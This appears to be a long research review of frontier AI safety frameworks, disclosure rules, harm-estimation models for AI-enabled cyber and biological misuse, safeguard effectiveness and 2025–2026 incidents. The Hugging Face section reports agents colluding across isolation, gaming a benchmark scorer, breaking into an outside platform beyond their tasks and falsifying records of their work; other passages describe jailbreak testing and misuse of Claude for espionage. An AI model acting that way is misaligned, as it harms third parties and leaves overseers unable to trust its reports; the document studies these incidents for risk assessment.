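*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) grades companies' safety rules rather than their system cards. It scores 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve their scores substantially without inventing anything new.

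The frameworks scored especially low on stating how much risk is acceptable, with every company below 25%. Phrases such as "may consider" also left companies free to decide later whether to pause. The grades measure written commitments, and a company could do better or worse in practice. They predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

### What the law requires

In the EU, the AI Act is the binding law. A developer can show that it complies by signing the code of practice. The three sets of rules stand as follows in December 2026:

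| Rules | What developers must disclose | Status | What they may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A public safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model that summarizes catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | In force since January 2026 | Trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
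| EU code of practice | A full framework and model report to the EU's AI Office, and public summaries where needed to assess or reduce risk | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | From the public summaries, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
| New York's RAISE Act | A public safety framework, and reports of serious incidents to the state within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Similar sensitive details |

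SB 53's fullest duties apply to companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. If a company redacts a document, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A vague framework is harder to violate, which gives companies a reason not to be specific.

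None of these rules requires as much detail as STREAM. A company could meet California's requirements by publishing a summary of its biological tests that omits the number of questions and the refusal rule. The European regulator can see more, but its copy doesn't help outside researchers.

The US government also tests models before release, but the public knows little about the arrangement. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), an executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and OpenAI initially limited the release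 of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell which tests the government runs or what result would delay a model's release. Release after such a review is weak evidence that a model is safe, because the reviewers may have been looking for something else.

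### How much developers should disclose

Companies have a good reason to keep some details private, because a full account of how a model could help with a pathogen might help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* suggests publishing general methods, main findings, human baselines and limitations. Companies would share detailed threat scenarios and methods only with trusted experts and governments, and specific weaknesses in a model only with those who need to act on them.

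This argument doesn't apply to most of what STREAM asks for. An attacker learns nothing useful from the number of questions, the number of runs or the size of the error bars. The Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing one sample question with any hazardous details removed, yet none of the three cards that Reed and colleagues graded included one. Elicitation is a harder case because a description of how testers got the best performance from a model could help others do the same. Forum members and experts did not agree on whether to publish it.

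McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show hazardous details to an independent body and print that body's statement in the card. OpenAI did part of this with Astra. It showed its three biological attack scenarios to selected outsiders for "feedback and validation", but its card neither names the outsiders nor reports their conclusions. A signed statement from them would reveal little that OpenAI needs to keep secret, and readers would not have to rely on the company alone.

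Some experts consulted by the Forum think that a company should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This seems right, because the company may use such a claim to justify weaker safeguards, and a poorly run test can miss an ability that the model has.

Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold some evidence than other evidence. Details of a training method could help a rival catch up, and so could the internal data on research speed that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. A refusal rule or a human baseline has little commercial value. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the risk of sharing secrets with evaluators through confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and tests that run on the developer's own servers.

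The evaluators' dependence on developers is harder to fix. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members carry out outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the companies. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings might not be invited back. METR's public criticism of Anthropic's risk report shows that evaluators with access don't always keep quiet, but outsiders can't see which criticisms an evaluator decided not to make. A legal right to a minimum period of access would help more than any evaluator's own code of conduct.

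Wider access would also require better security at the evaluators. UK AISI can switch off developers' cyber classifiers and give a model open internet access, because a capable attacker might do the same. On July 28, during a test under those conditions, the institute's monitoring detected data leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. By October, UK AISI had changed its security and said it had more work to do.

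## How can a capability score be turned into an estimate of harm?

Turning a capability score into an estimate of harm requires assumptions about attackers, targets and defenses. Researchers have used this approach to estimate harm from cybercrime at tens of billions of dollars a year, but those estimates depend more on the assumptions than on the scores. For biological attacks, the main estimates are experts' forecasts.

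### The formula

A model may change the number of attempted attacks per year (N), the chance that each succeeds (P), and the harm per success (H). Risk modelers therefore calculate N × P × H for each kind of attack, once with AI and once without, and add up the differences.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at some crime, 10% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $100 million. If a model raises each of these three numbers by 20%, the total becomes 1.2³ × $100 million, or about $173 million.

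| Term | What a benchmark can tell | What else the estimate needs |
|---|---|---|
| N, attempts | Almost nothing | How many people want to attack, and how many more would try with a better tool |
| P, chance of success | Whether a model can do some of the steps | The user's skill, the defenses, and steps the test leaves out |
| H, harm per success | Very little | Which targets attackers choose and how fast victims recover |

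Benchmarks are best at showing whether a capability exists, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a workshop with 22 experts. They are much worse at showing how likely people are to use the capability or how much damage would follow. No known equation connects a score to N, P or H. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore relies on experts to look at what a model can do and estimate each term by judgement.

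The same gap exists for tests of how often a model misbehaves. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimates harm by multiplying a model's failure rate by how common the situation is in real use and how severe the harm would be. A safety benchmark supplies only the failure rate. The resulting estimate is meant to give only the right order of magnitude.

### Chains of steps

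Many attacks need several steps to succeed. The chance of overall success is the product of the chances for each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Take an invented attack with three steps, the last of which is physical work that a model can't do:

without the model: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.008

with the model: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.0144

Raising the probability of one step from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the total probability by 1.8, whatever the probabilities of the other steps. Here the total rises from 0.8% to 1.44%, or about six more successes per thousand attempts. Even a model that made the first two steps certain couldn't raise the total above 2%. A small increase may still be too much if a success would be catastrophic. If a success would kill 10,000 people, the rise from 0.8% to 1.44% adds 64 expected deaths per attempt.

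The 2% limit also assumes that there is only one way to do the physical step. Suppose a second method works 10% of the time, independently of the first, and an attacker can try both. The chance that at least one works is:

1 − (0.98 × 0.90) = 0.118

The attacker's total chance with the model is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.118, or about 8.5%, nearly six times as high as before. An analyst who considered only one method would have missed most of the risk. Anterola and colleagues find that two stages of a biological attack have alternative methods, so a calculation with one method per stage gives too low an estimate.

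Physical barriers can also weaken. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents may soon coordinate specialized biological software and automated laboratories, which would reduce the expertise people need. In the invented attack, raising the physical step from 2% to 10% would multiply the total by five, a much larger increase than the one from the model's help with the first step.

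Multiplying average success rates causes another error when some attackers are much better than others. Suppose an attack has two steps, and half the attackers succeed at each step 90% of the time while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives a 25% success rate for the whole attack. The actual rate is (0.81 + 0.01) ÷ 2, or 41%, because attackers who pass one step tend to pass the other. Models' abilities also tend to rise together, yet Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent.

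### An estimate for cybercrime

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues applied the formula to cybercrime. They started from other researchers' estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divided this among ten kinds of attack. They then estimated that Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in harm if anyone could use it through a public API, which Anthropic never allowed.

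Their figures for ransomware against large organizations show how the method works. Without AI, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and a loss of $4 million per success, which makes $100 billion. They assume that the model leads to 10% more attempts and that 60% of these succeed:

5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

The 60% is Mythos Preview's completion rate on the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step cyber range. It affects only two of the ten kinds of attack, and those two together add $18 billion. Most of the rest, $49.65 billion, comes from high-volume crime such as phishing, for which the authors chose the inputs. By their figures, a model that never finished the range would still add $49.9 billion, so the best measurement of capability in the calculation accounts for only about a quarter of the result.

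The paper describes its inputs as illustrative and explains that the ten baseline figures were chosen to add up to $500 billion. It also notes that its evidence on ransomware conflicts, because multiplying step-by-step estimates from an earlier study gives a success rate of 8.4% instead of 60%. With the lower rate, the $18 billion would shrink to about $2.5 billion.

Anterola and colleagues describe their estimate as an upper bound because it leaves out any benefit to defenders. A model that can find flaws can also help fix them. If defensive AI prevented half of the added harm from high-volume crime, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, and if it prevented all of that harm, the total would fall to $18.25 billion.

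It may not be one, because the calculation applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts. If existing ransomware gangs used the model too and also succeeded 60% of the time, the added harm from that one kind of attack would be:

(55,000 × 0.60 × $4 million) − $100 billion = $32 billion

This is $20 billion more than the authors' figure.

### Why the same method gives no number for biology

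Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach for biological weapons and decided that there was too little evidence to produce a number. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the modern record gives no usable value for N. Nobody has observed how often such an attack succeeds from start to finish, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but there are no data to check their estimates against.

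Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that covers the whole chain of steps, that several organizations have validated, and that still separates the best models, but they found none. They most want expert estimates of how much models help at the physical and hands-on stages, because more help with the written stages may hardly change the total.

### Other models and forecasts

SaferAI, a research organization that works on AI risk management, produced a more elaborate model of cyber risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) described nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a major state. Nine cybersecurity experts considered a series of increasingly difficult hacking tasks and estimated, for each one, how an AI model that could do it would change the number of attackers and attempts, the chance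 of success at each step, and the damage.

Each expert made about 50 estimates for a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller business. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and the human experts' estimate of the added risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's.

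The human experts also disagreed with each other much more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1 while the number of attackers has no upper limit. Still, the largest disagreements were about N and H, the terms that benchmarks inform least.

Murray and colleagues found that the AI of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and appeared to reduce it in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' responses suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but their ranges were also narrower than those in the baseline estimates, which pulled the averages down. The decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI reduces these harms. Anterola and colleagues, who assessed a stronger model, put ransomware against large organizations among the larger sources of added harm.

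In biology, some researchers ask experts to estimate the overall risk directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists and 22 experienced forecasters. The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models had certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That increase of 1.2 percentage points means about 1,200 more expected deaths a year. The forecasts combine N and P in one judgement, so a reader can't tell whether the specialists expected more attempts or a higher success rate.

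Uplift trials can also inform such forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results of Active Site's laboratory trial. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would become only twice as likely. One way to get that result is to assume that novices account for a quarter of the risk, since (0.25 × 5) + 0.75 = 2.

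*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses an explicit model to make a similar connection. It supposes that AI enables another 10% of people with science degrees to make a complex pathogen and also helps them plan an attack. It then uses historical cases and expert estimates to calculate how much the yearly chance of an epidemic would change. An uplift trial comes closer than any question set to measuring that share of people.

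Broader forecasts are of little use for estimating the harm from a particular model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert saw a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median for experienced forecasters was 70%. If the risk were the same every year, these would be annual chances of roughly 4% and 5%. A reader can't work out how much one release adds to those chances from the scores on its system card.

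### The same model under different access conditions

These estimates depend on who can use the model and what it will do for them. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share their weights, as their successors do, but Fable 5's classifiers pass flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. At launch in June 2026, Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies. It also planned a program to give selected biologists Mythos 5 with the biology safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on.

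One set of weights therefore produces at least three products, each with a different likely number of attackers and a different chance of success.

Anterola and colleagues represent access with a multiplier, where 100% is the harm from a model that anyone can use through a public interface. They apply it to their estimate for Mythos Preview:

| Access | Assumed multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
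| Weights anyone can download | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| Public interface | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 45% to 60% | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.1% to 9% | $0.32 billion |
| Inside the company only | About 0% | Less than $0.01 billion |

Where the table gives a range, the multiplier depends on the attacker. The ranges reflect an assumption that vetting keeps out almost all low-skilled criminals but fewer government hackers, who can pose as legitimate customers. Nobody has measured any of these multipliers. The filter row seems the obvious one to use for Fable 5, but it is based on the assumption that filters remove only about half of the harm. That estimate could be far too low for a product that hands flagged requests to a weaker model, or about right if attackers learn to get around the classifiers.

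When a model's weights are open, the developer loses control of the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum notes that people can modify such models, train them further or connect them to other tools in ways that get around the original protections. The developer also can't withdraw the model once people have downloaded the weights. Anthropic was able to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after their launch, and later restore it, because the weights weren't public. For an open-weight model, the helpful-only score is therefore a much better guide to the capabilities an attacker will have than the score with safeguards on.

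### How well do safeguards work?

A safeguard's effect depends on how often attackers get past it and how much the model helps them when they do. Suppose an attack succeeds 60% of the time with the full model and 5% of the time with the weaker one that replaces it. If one attacker in ten gets around the classifiers, the average success rate is:

(0.1 × 60%) + (0.9 × 5%) = 10.5%

If only one in a hundred gets around the classifiers, the rate falls to about 5.6%. Better classifiers would hardly lower it further, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the weaker model.

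No developer publishes a bypass rate for real attackers, who don't announce themselves. Anthropic instead reported several tests of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Some of them looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get around the safeguards on a wide range of requests:

| Test | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber evaluations with the safeguards on | The model made no progress | Testers didn't try to evade the safeguards |
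| Single harmful requests, some using 30 public jailbreak methods | The model complied with none | Attackers can spread a task over many messages or invent new methods |
| Outside bug bounty, over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreaks | An attacker may need a method for only one task |
| Brief test by the UK AI Security Institute | Progress toward a universal jailbreak | The institute had little time |

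These results are good evidence that Fable 5 stops casual misuse, but weaker evidence that it stops determined attackers, since the institute made progress quickly. Anthropic thinks nobody can completely prevent universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. It keeps records of all use of these models for 30 days, partly for this purpose.

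Safeguards also block harmless work. Anthropic said that Fable 5's classifiers trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure isn't an error rate. If one in 10,000 sessions were malicious and the classifiers triggered in 4% of them all, they would flag about 400 of every 10,000 sessions to catch at most one attacker. A developer could make the figure look better by making the classifiers less sensitive, even if more attackers got through.

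*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report how often safeguards block harmless requests, how easily people can bypass them, and how the model performs once they do. It recommends separate reports for each major version of the product, since one model may have different protections on different platforms. Current evaluations mostly test the safeguards on the model itself. Much less is known about whether account checks keep out criminals or whether monitoring catches them in time.

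### Should expected harm decide releases?

Murray and colleagues argue that a company that doesn't estimate risk can't show how much its safeguards reduce that risk or whether they are sufficient. Nuclear power and aviation moved from verbal descriptions of risk to numbers for similar reasons. Numbers also make disagreements easier to locate, since two experts who both call a risk "low" may not notice that one expects ten times as many attackers as the other.

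Anterola and colleagues add that a shared unit of harm would make companies' thresholds comparable and give companies a target for safeguards. For example, to keep the added harm from Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

There are serious objections to these models. Jackson and colleagues report that many experts at their workshop doubted whether the data could support detailed models, which may give a false impression of accuracy. Small changes to uncertain inputs can reverse a model's conclusion. Most models also assume that the attack and the defense stay fixed, although both change from month to month. And since no list of scenarios is complete, the total estimate may be too low, which is dangerous when a company uses that estimate to show that a release is safe.

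The choice of limit is another problem. Anterola and colleagues take their $1 billion limit from California's law, which applies it to damage from a single incident, and use it for a whole year of crime around the world, a mismatch they acknowledge. The limit is only 0.2% of their $500 billion baseline, and by their figures even a model that never finished the cyber range would exceed it about 50 times over. Almost any capable public model would fail this test, so it can't help a company decide which models to release.

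The two sides are closer in practice than they seem. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. Anterola and colleagues say that their proposed trigger, a full completion of the cyber range, would stand even if their dollar figures changed. The two sides still disagree about whether better data could make estimates of expected harm reliable enough to base release decisions on.

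For now, the estimates are better suited to comparisons than to measuring total harm. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can produce very different estimates of total damage and still show that the same safeguard would prevent the most harm. A company can therefore choose a safeguard without knowing the total. To clear a model for release, the company would need a credible upper limit on the harm, and none of these estimates provides one.

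A company that releases a model without estimating the harm has still judged the risk acceptable, but others can't check its assumptions. In cybersecurity, researchers could eventually compare their estimates with actual losses. Jackson and colleagues warn that this will be hard because incident records seldom show what AI contributed, and because attacks made without AI, which are needed as a baseline, are becoming harder to identify.

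## What do real attacks and incidents show?

AI-assisted cyberattacks have become more common, and in some of them AI agents did most of the work. Most public cases involve models weaker than those with the most alarming system cards, or models that investigators can't identify. In biology, Anthropic has described five worrying research projects that used its models, but none is a confirmed attempt to make a weapon.

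### Attacks that AI largely ran

In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that it had stopped a spying operation by a group it linked to the Chinese state. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the group disguised its work as defensive security testing, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself. The roughly 30 targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

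No risk level in a system card had indicated that this attack was possible. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, and OpenAI didn't treat any model as High in cybersecurity until three months later. But the 80 to 90% figure describes how the group divided the work between Claude and people, and doesn't measure uplift. A state-backed group might have attacked many of the same targets without Claude by using more people.

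Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole over 300,000 identity records from a government authority in North Africa. The group had automated most of its work, including changing its tools when security products detected them. Models have scored poorly on tests of evasion, but this group could partly make up for that by retrying automatically.

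In one case, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. CyberScoop also reports that a group of Chinese undergraduates used Claude to produce exploits.

Anthropic calls these cases "the most notable and novel" it found, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like. A broader sample is the 832 accounts Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. This sample is also biased, because it leaves out everyone Anthropic didn't catch.

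OpenAI and Anthropic have no capability threshold for fraud or conventional weapons, so harm from either could grow without changing any risk level in their system cards. One studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, whose test flight apparently failed.

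### The rise in autumn 2026

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using software originally written for security testing to have AI agents run attacks, with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but also noisy and easy to detect. The NCSC said that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

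The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use one of these programs, Artex. It was reportedly used in an October break-in at the European Commission. According to Martin, the NCSC named five other programs of this kind and said that such tools come and go.

*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on November 3 that experts had seen a surge in newly discovered flaws but no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the British agency described a marked rise in attacks. The agency's two statements can both be true if attackers mostly got in through old weaknesses, such as forgotten access keys, that AI agents now find in minutes.

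These attacks resemble the danger behind OpenAI's High level, in which a model removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. They provide no evidence of the Critical danger, in which a model finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-protected systems. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on December 1, gives a stronger warning. But KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that this warning followed tests in which two models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range. The warning is a reason to expect worse attacks, but it does not report that any have happened.

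### Twice as many flaws, and the same share exploited

The figures on software flaws look more reassuring, because the share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4% even as the number of recorded flaws has grown. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws recorded in 2026 by November 13. A slightly different count gives 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

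A steady share of a doubled total still means twice as many exploited flaws:

1.4% of 48,150 ≈ 670

1.4% of 100,222 ≈ 1,400

VulnCheck's own list of exploited flaws had 1,363 entries for 2026 by mid-November. The size of the increase depends on which 2025 figure is used. The total is already 54% above the 884 flaws that VulnCheck (2026) added to its list in 2025, which included some published earlier. It is more than three times the 422 flaws that CyberScoop reported were both published and exploited in 2025. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) cites a Google estimate that exploitation had grown by almost 100%.

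The share is a poor measure of danger. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks both counts, deliberately does not calculate it, because more organizations can now add flaws to the public catalogue, which raises the total without any change in attackers' behavior. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that organizations have been clearing backlogs. If many of the new entries are minor flaws that attackers would ignore, a constant share could mean that attackers are exploiting more of the serious ones.

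Attackers are also exploiting flaws sooner after publication. The median delay fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, so organizations have less time to install a fix.

Security flaws that researchers found with AI have so far been no more dangerous than others. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%. Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reports that one of the company's researchers concluded that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. This is good evidence that AI-assisted research hasn't simply given attackers more flaws to exploit. But it reveals little about how attackers use AI themselves, because they don't report which flaws they found with it.

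All these counts also miss some exploitation. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on medical records software that began within a day of the flaws being added to the catalogue. VulnCheck saw the attacks because its decoy systems recorded more than 1,000 of them in 23 days. None of the flaws was on the US government's list of exploited flaws.

### The Hugging Face break-in

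The best-documented AI break-in of 2026 happened in July, without a human attacker. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the exploit-building benchmark, when some of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark, and they looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, even though they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks.

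According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to get the benchmark's solutions. METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They already had a shortcut to the answers but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. METR believes OpenAI never added this check, so the shortcut would have worked and the break-in gained the agents nothing.

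Safeguards for customers couldn't have prevented this, because no customer was involved. A model can cause harm while the developer is still collecting its system card scores. The tests included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High rather than Critical, and a more persistent model that OpenAI hadn't released. Working together, the agents reached goals that none could have reached alone, so a single agent's score can understate what a large group could do.

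The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This matters for every system card claim based on reading transcripts, including claims that a model behaved well.

METR's investigation covered mainly July 7 to 13 and left out a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and METR says these agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says nothing important was removed beyond what the report marks. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing decisions.

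The incident affected how developers assess risk. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents during cyber tests. Its own agents had also escaped test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. Neither label has a number attached, so nobody can tell how much the estimated risk rose.

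In August, OpenAI announced isolated test environments, tighter network restrictions and monitoring of Astra in all its agentic uses, including training and evaluation. OpenAI said it was responding to Astra's possible Critical rating and that Astra had played no part in the break-in, but these measures address the same kind of danger. METR wants companies to go further by logging all such incidents and letting independent researchers investigate the worst.

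### Biological research that worried Anthropic

Anthropic's September report also contains five biological cases. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had published evidence of this kind before.

| Case | What the user did with Claude | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Sought help with a grant application for research that could make the virus more harmful | Blocked the application, though Claude later helped edit related papers |
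| Bird flu | Planned and analyzed research on how the virus adapts to mammals | Confined the user to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Poxviruses | Had Opus 5 write a complete grant application in about an hour | Allowed it, since the stated aim was to weaken a virus |
| Venoms | Built a collection of venom molecules and a system for improving them | Mostly allowed it |
| Toxins | Redesigned toxins and wrote progress reports that hid their identities | Mostly allowed it |

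The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. Each project could serve medicine or defense as well as weapons. All of the users hid their location to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions, which is weak evidence of bad intent because a cancer researcher in the same country would have had to do the same. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

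The report supports the conclusion that scientists in state-supported programs have used Claude covertly for research that could also help a weapons program. But Anthropic has not shown that any of them was building a weapon, or that Claude's help changed the outcome. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged the help to be mostly clerical. Outsiders can't check these judgments, because Anthropic withholds the names of the people, institutions and countries involved.

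The people in these cases were experts with laboratories, but Anthropic treats Opus 5 as CB-1, a level that covers people with only basic training who want to make known weapons. The experts were closer to the users covered by CB-2. Anthropic's classifiers also focus on CB-1 threats, which is why they let most of the toxin work through. Anthropic now thinks it can safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only through programs for vetted users.

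### How much a lack of attacks can show

The absence of AI-assisted biological attacks so far is only weak evidence that models are not yet a serious biological danger, because such attacks would be very rare even if the danger had grown a lot.

The specialists' forecasts in the last section can illustrate this. Suppose the yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic is either 0.3%, if models add nothing, or 1.5%, if they add a great deal. A year without an epidemic has a 99.7% chance in the first case and a 98.5% chance in the second. Someone who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should, after one quiet year, still give the dangerous case a probability of:

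0.985 ÷ (0.985 + 0.997) ≈ 49.7%

It would take about 90 quiet years to bring that down to 25%. In cybersecurity, where attacks happen every day, a few quiet months would be much more informative.

Safeguards make the lack of attacks even harder to interpret. If classifiers have stopped everyone who tried, the lack of attacks is evidence that the protected product is safe, but it doesn't show what the same model could do without the classifiers. In the chikungunya case, the users kept trying after Claude refused. Their platform began sending such requests to another company's more permissive model, where Anthropic could no longer see what happened to them.

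The public also might not hear about a failed attempt. Governments may keep it secret, and a company sees only activity on its own service. Under some customer agreements, including the one the chikungunya platform used, the company keeps no records. A person who runs an open model on their own computer leaves no record with any company.

### Why incidents are hard to tie to a risk level

Few of these incidents can be matched with a relevant risk level:

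| Incident | Models involved | Relevant level |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, disclosed November 2025 | Claude | None, as Anthropic has no cyber threshold |
| Anthropic's cyber cases, December 2025 to August 2026 | Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus | None, for the same reason |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | High for Sol; none published for the unreleased model |
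| Attacks reported by the NCSC, autumn 2026 | Cheap open models and resold access to others | Usually unknown |
| Poxvirus grant application, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as CB-1 |

Even identifying the model can be difficult. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. An investigator who found Kimi in an attacker's records could therefore blame the wrong model. The dating app studio gave different jobs to models from several companies. The ShinyHunters criminals used a victim's stolen account for about three weeks. Developers can see what a user asked for but often can't tell what damage followed, and the victim's investigators don't have the conversation.

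Open models also weaken the connection between a new system card and the number of attacks. The rise in attacks that the NCSC reported began in September, the month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, but the agency blamed freely available attack software, cheap open models and resold access. It saw none of the new exploits for which OpenAI rated Astra Critical. Attacks may grow most when an older level of ability becomes cheap and hard to monitor, which can happen long after the first model with that ability gets its card.

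Defenders use AI too. The head of the NCSC said in November that AI "is enabling vulnerabilities to be found and fixed faster than ever". If AI doubled the number of attempted break-ins and better defenses halved their success rate, the number of successful attacks would stay the same, even though models had become much more useful to attackers. But one of the agency's senior technologists has warned that attackers will probably benefit more in the short term, because autonomous defenses aren't yet reliable enough. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) also explains that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers.

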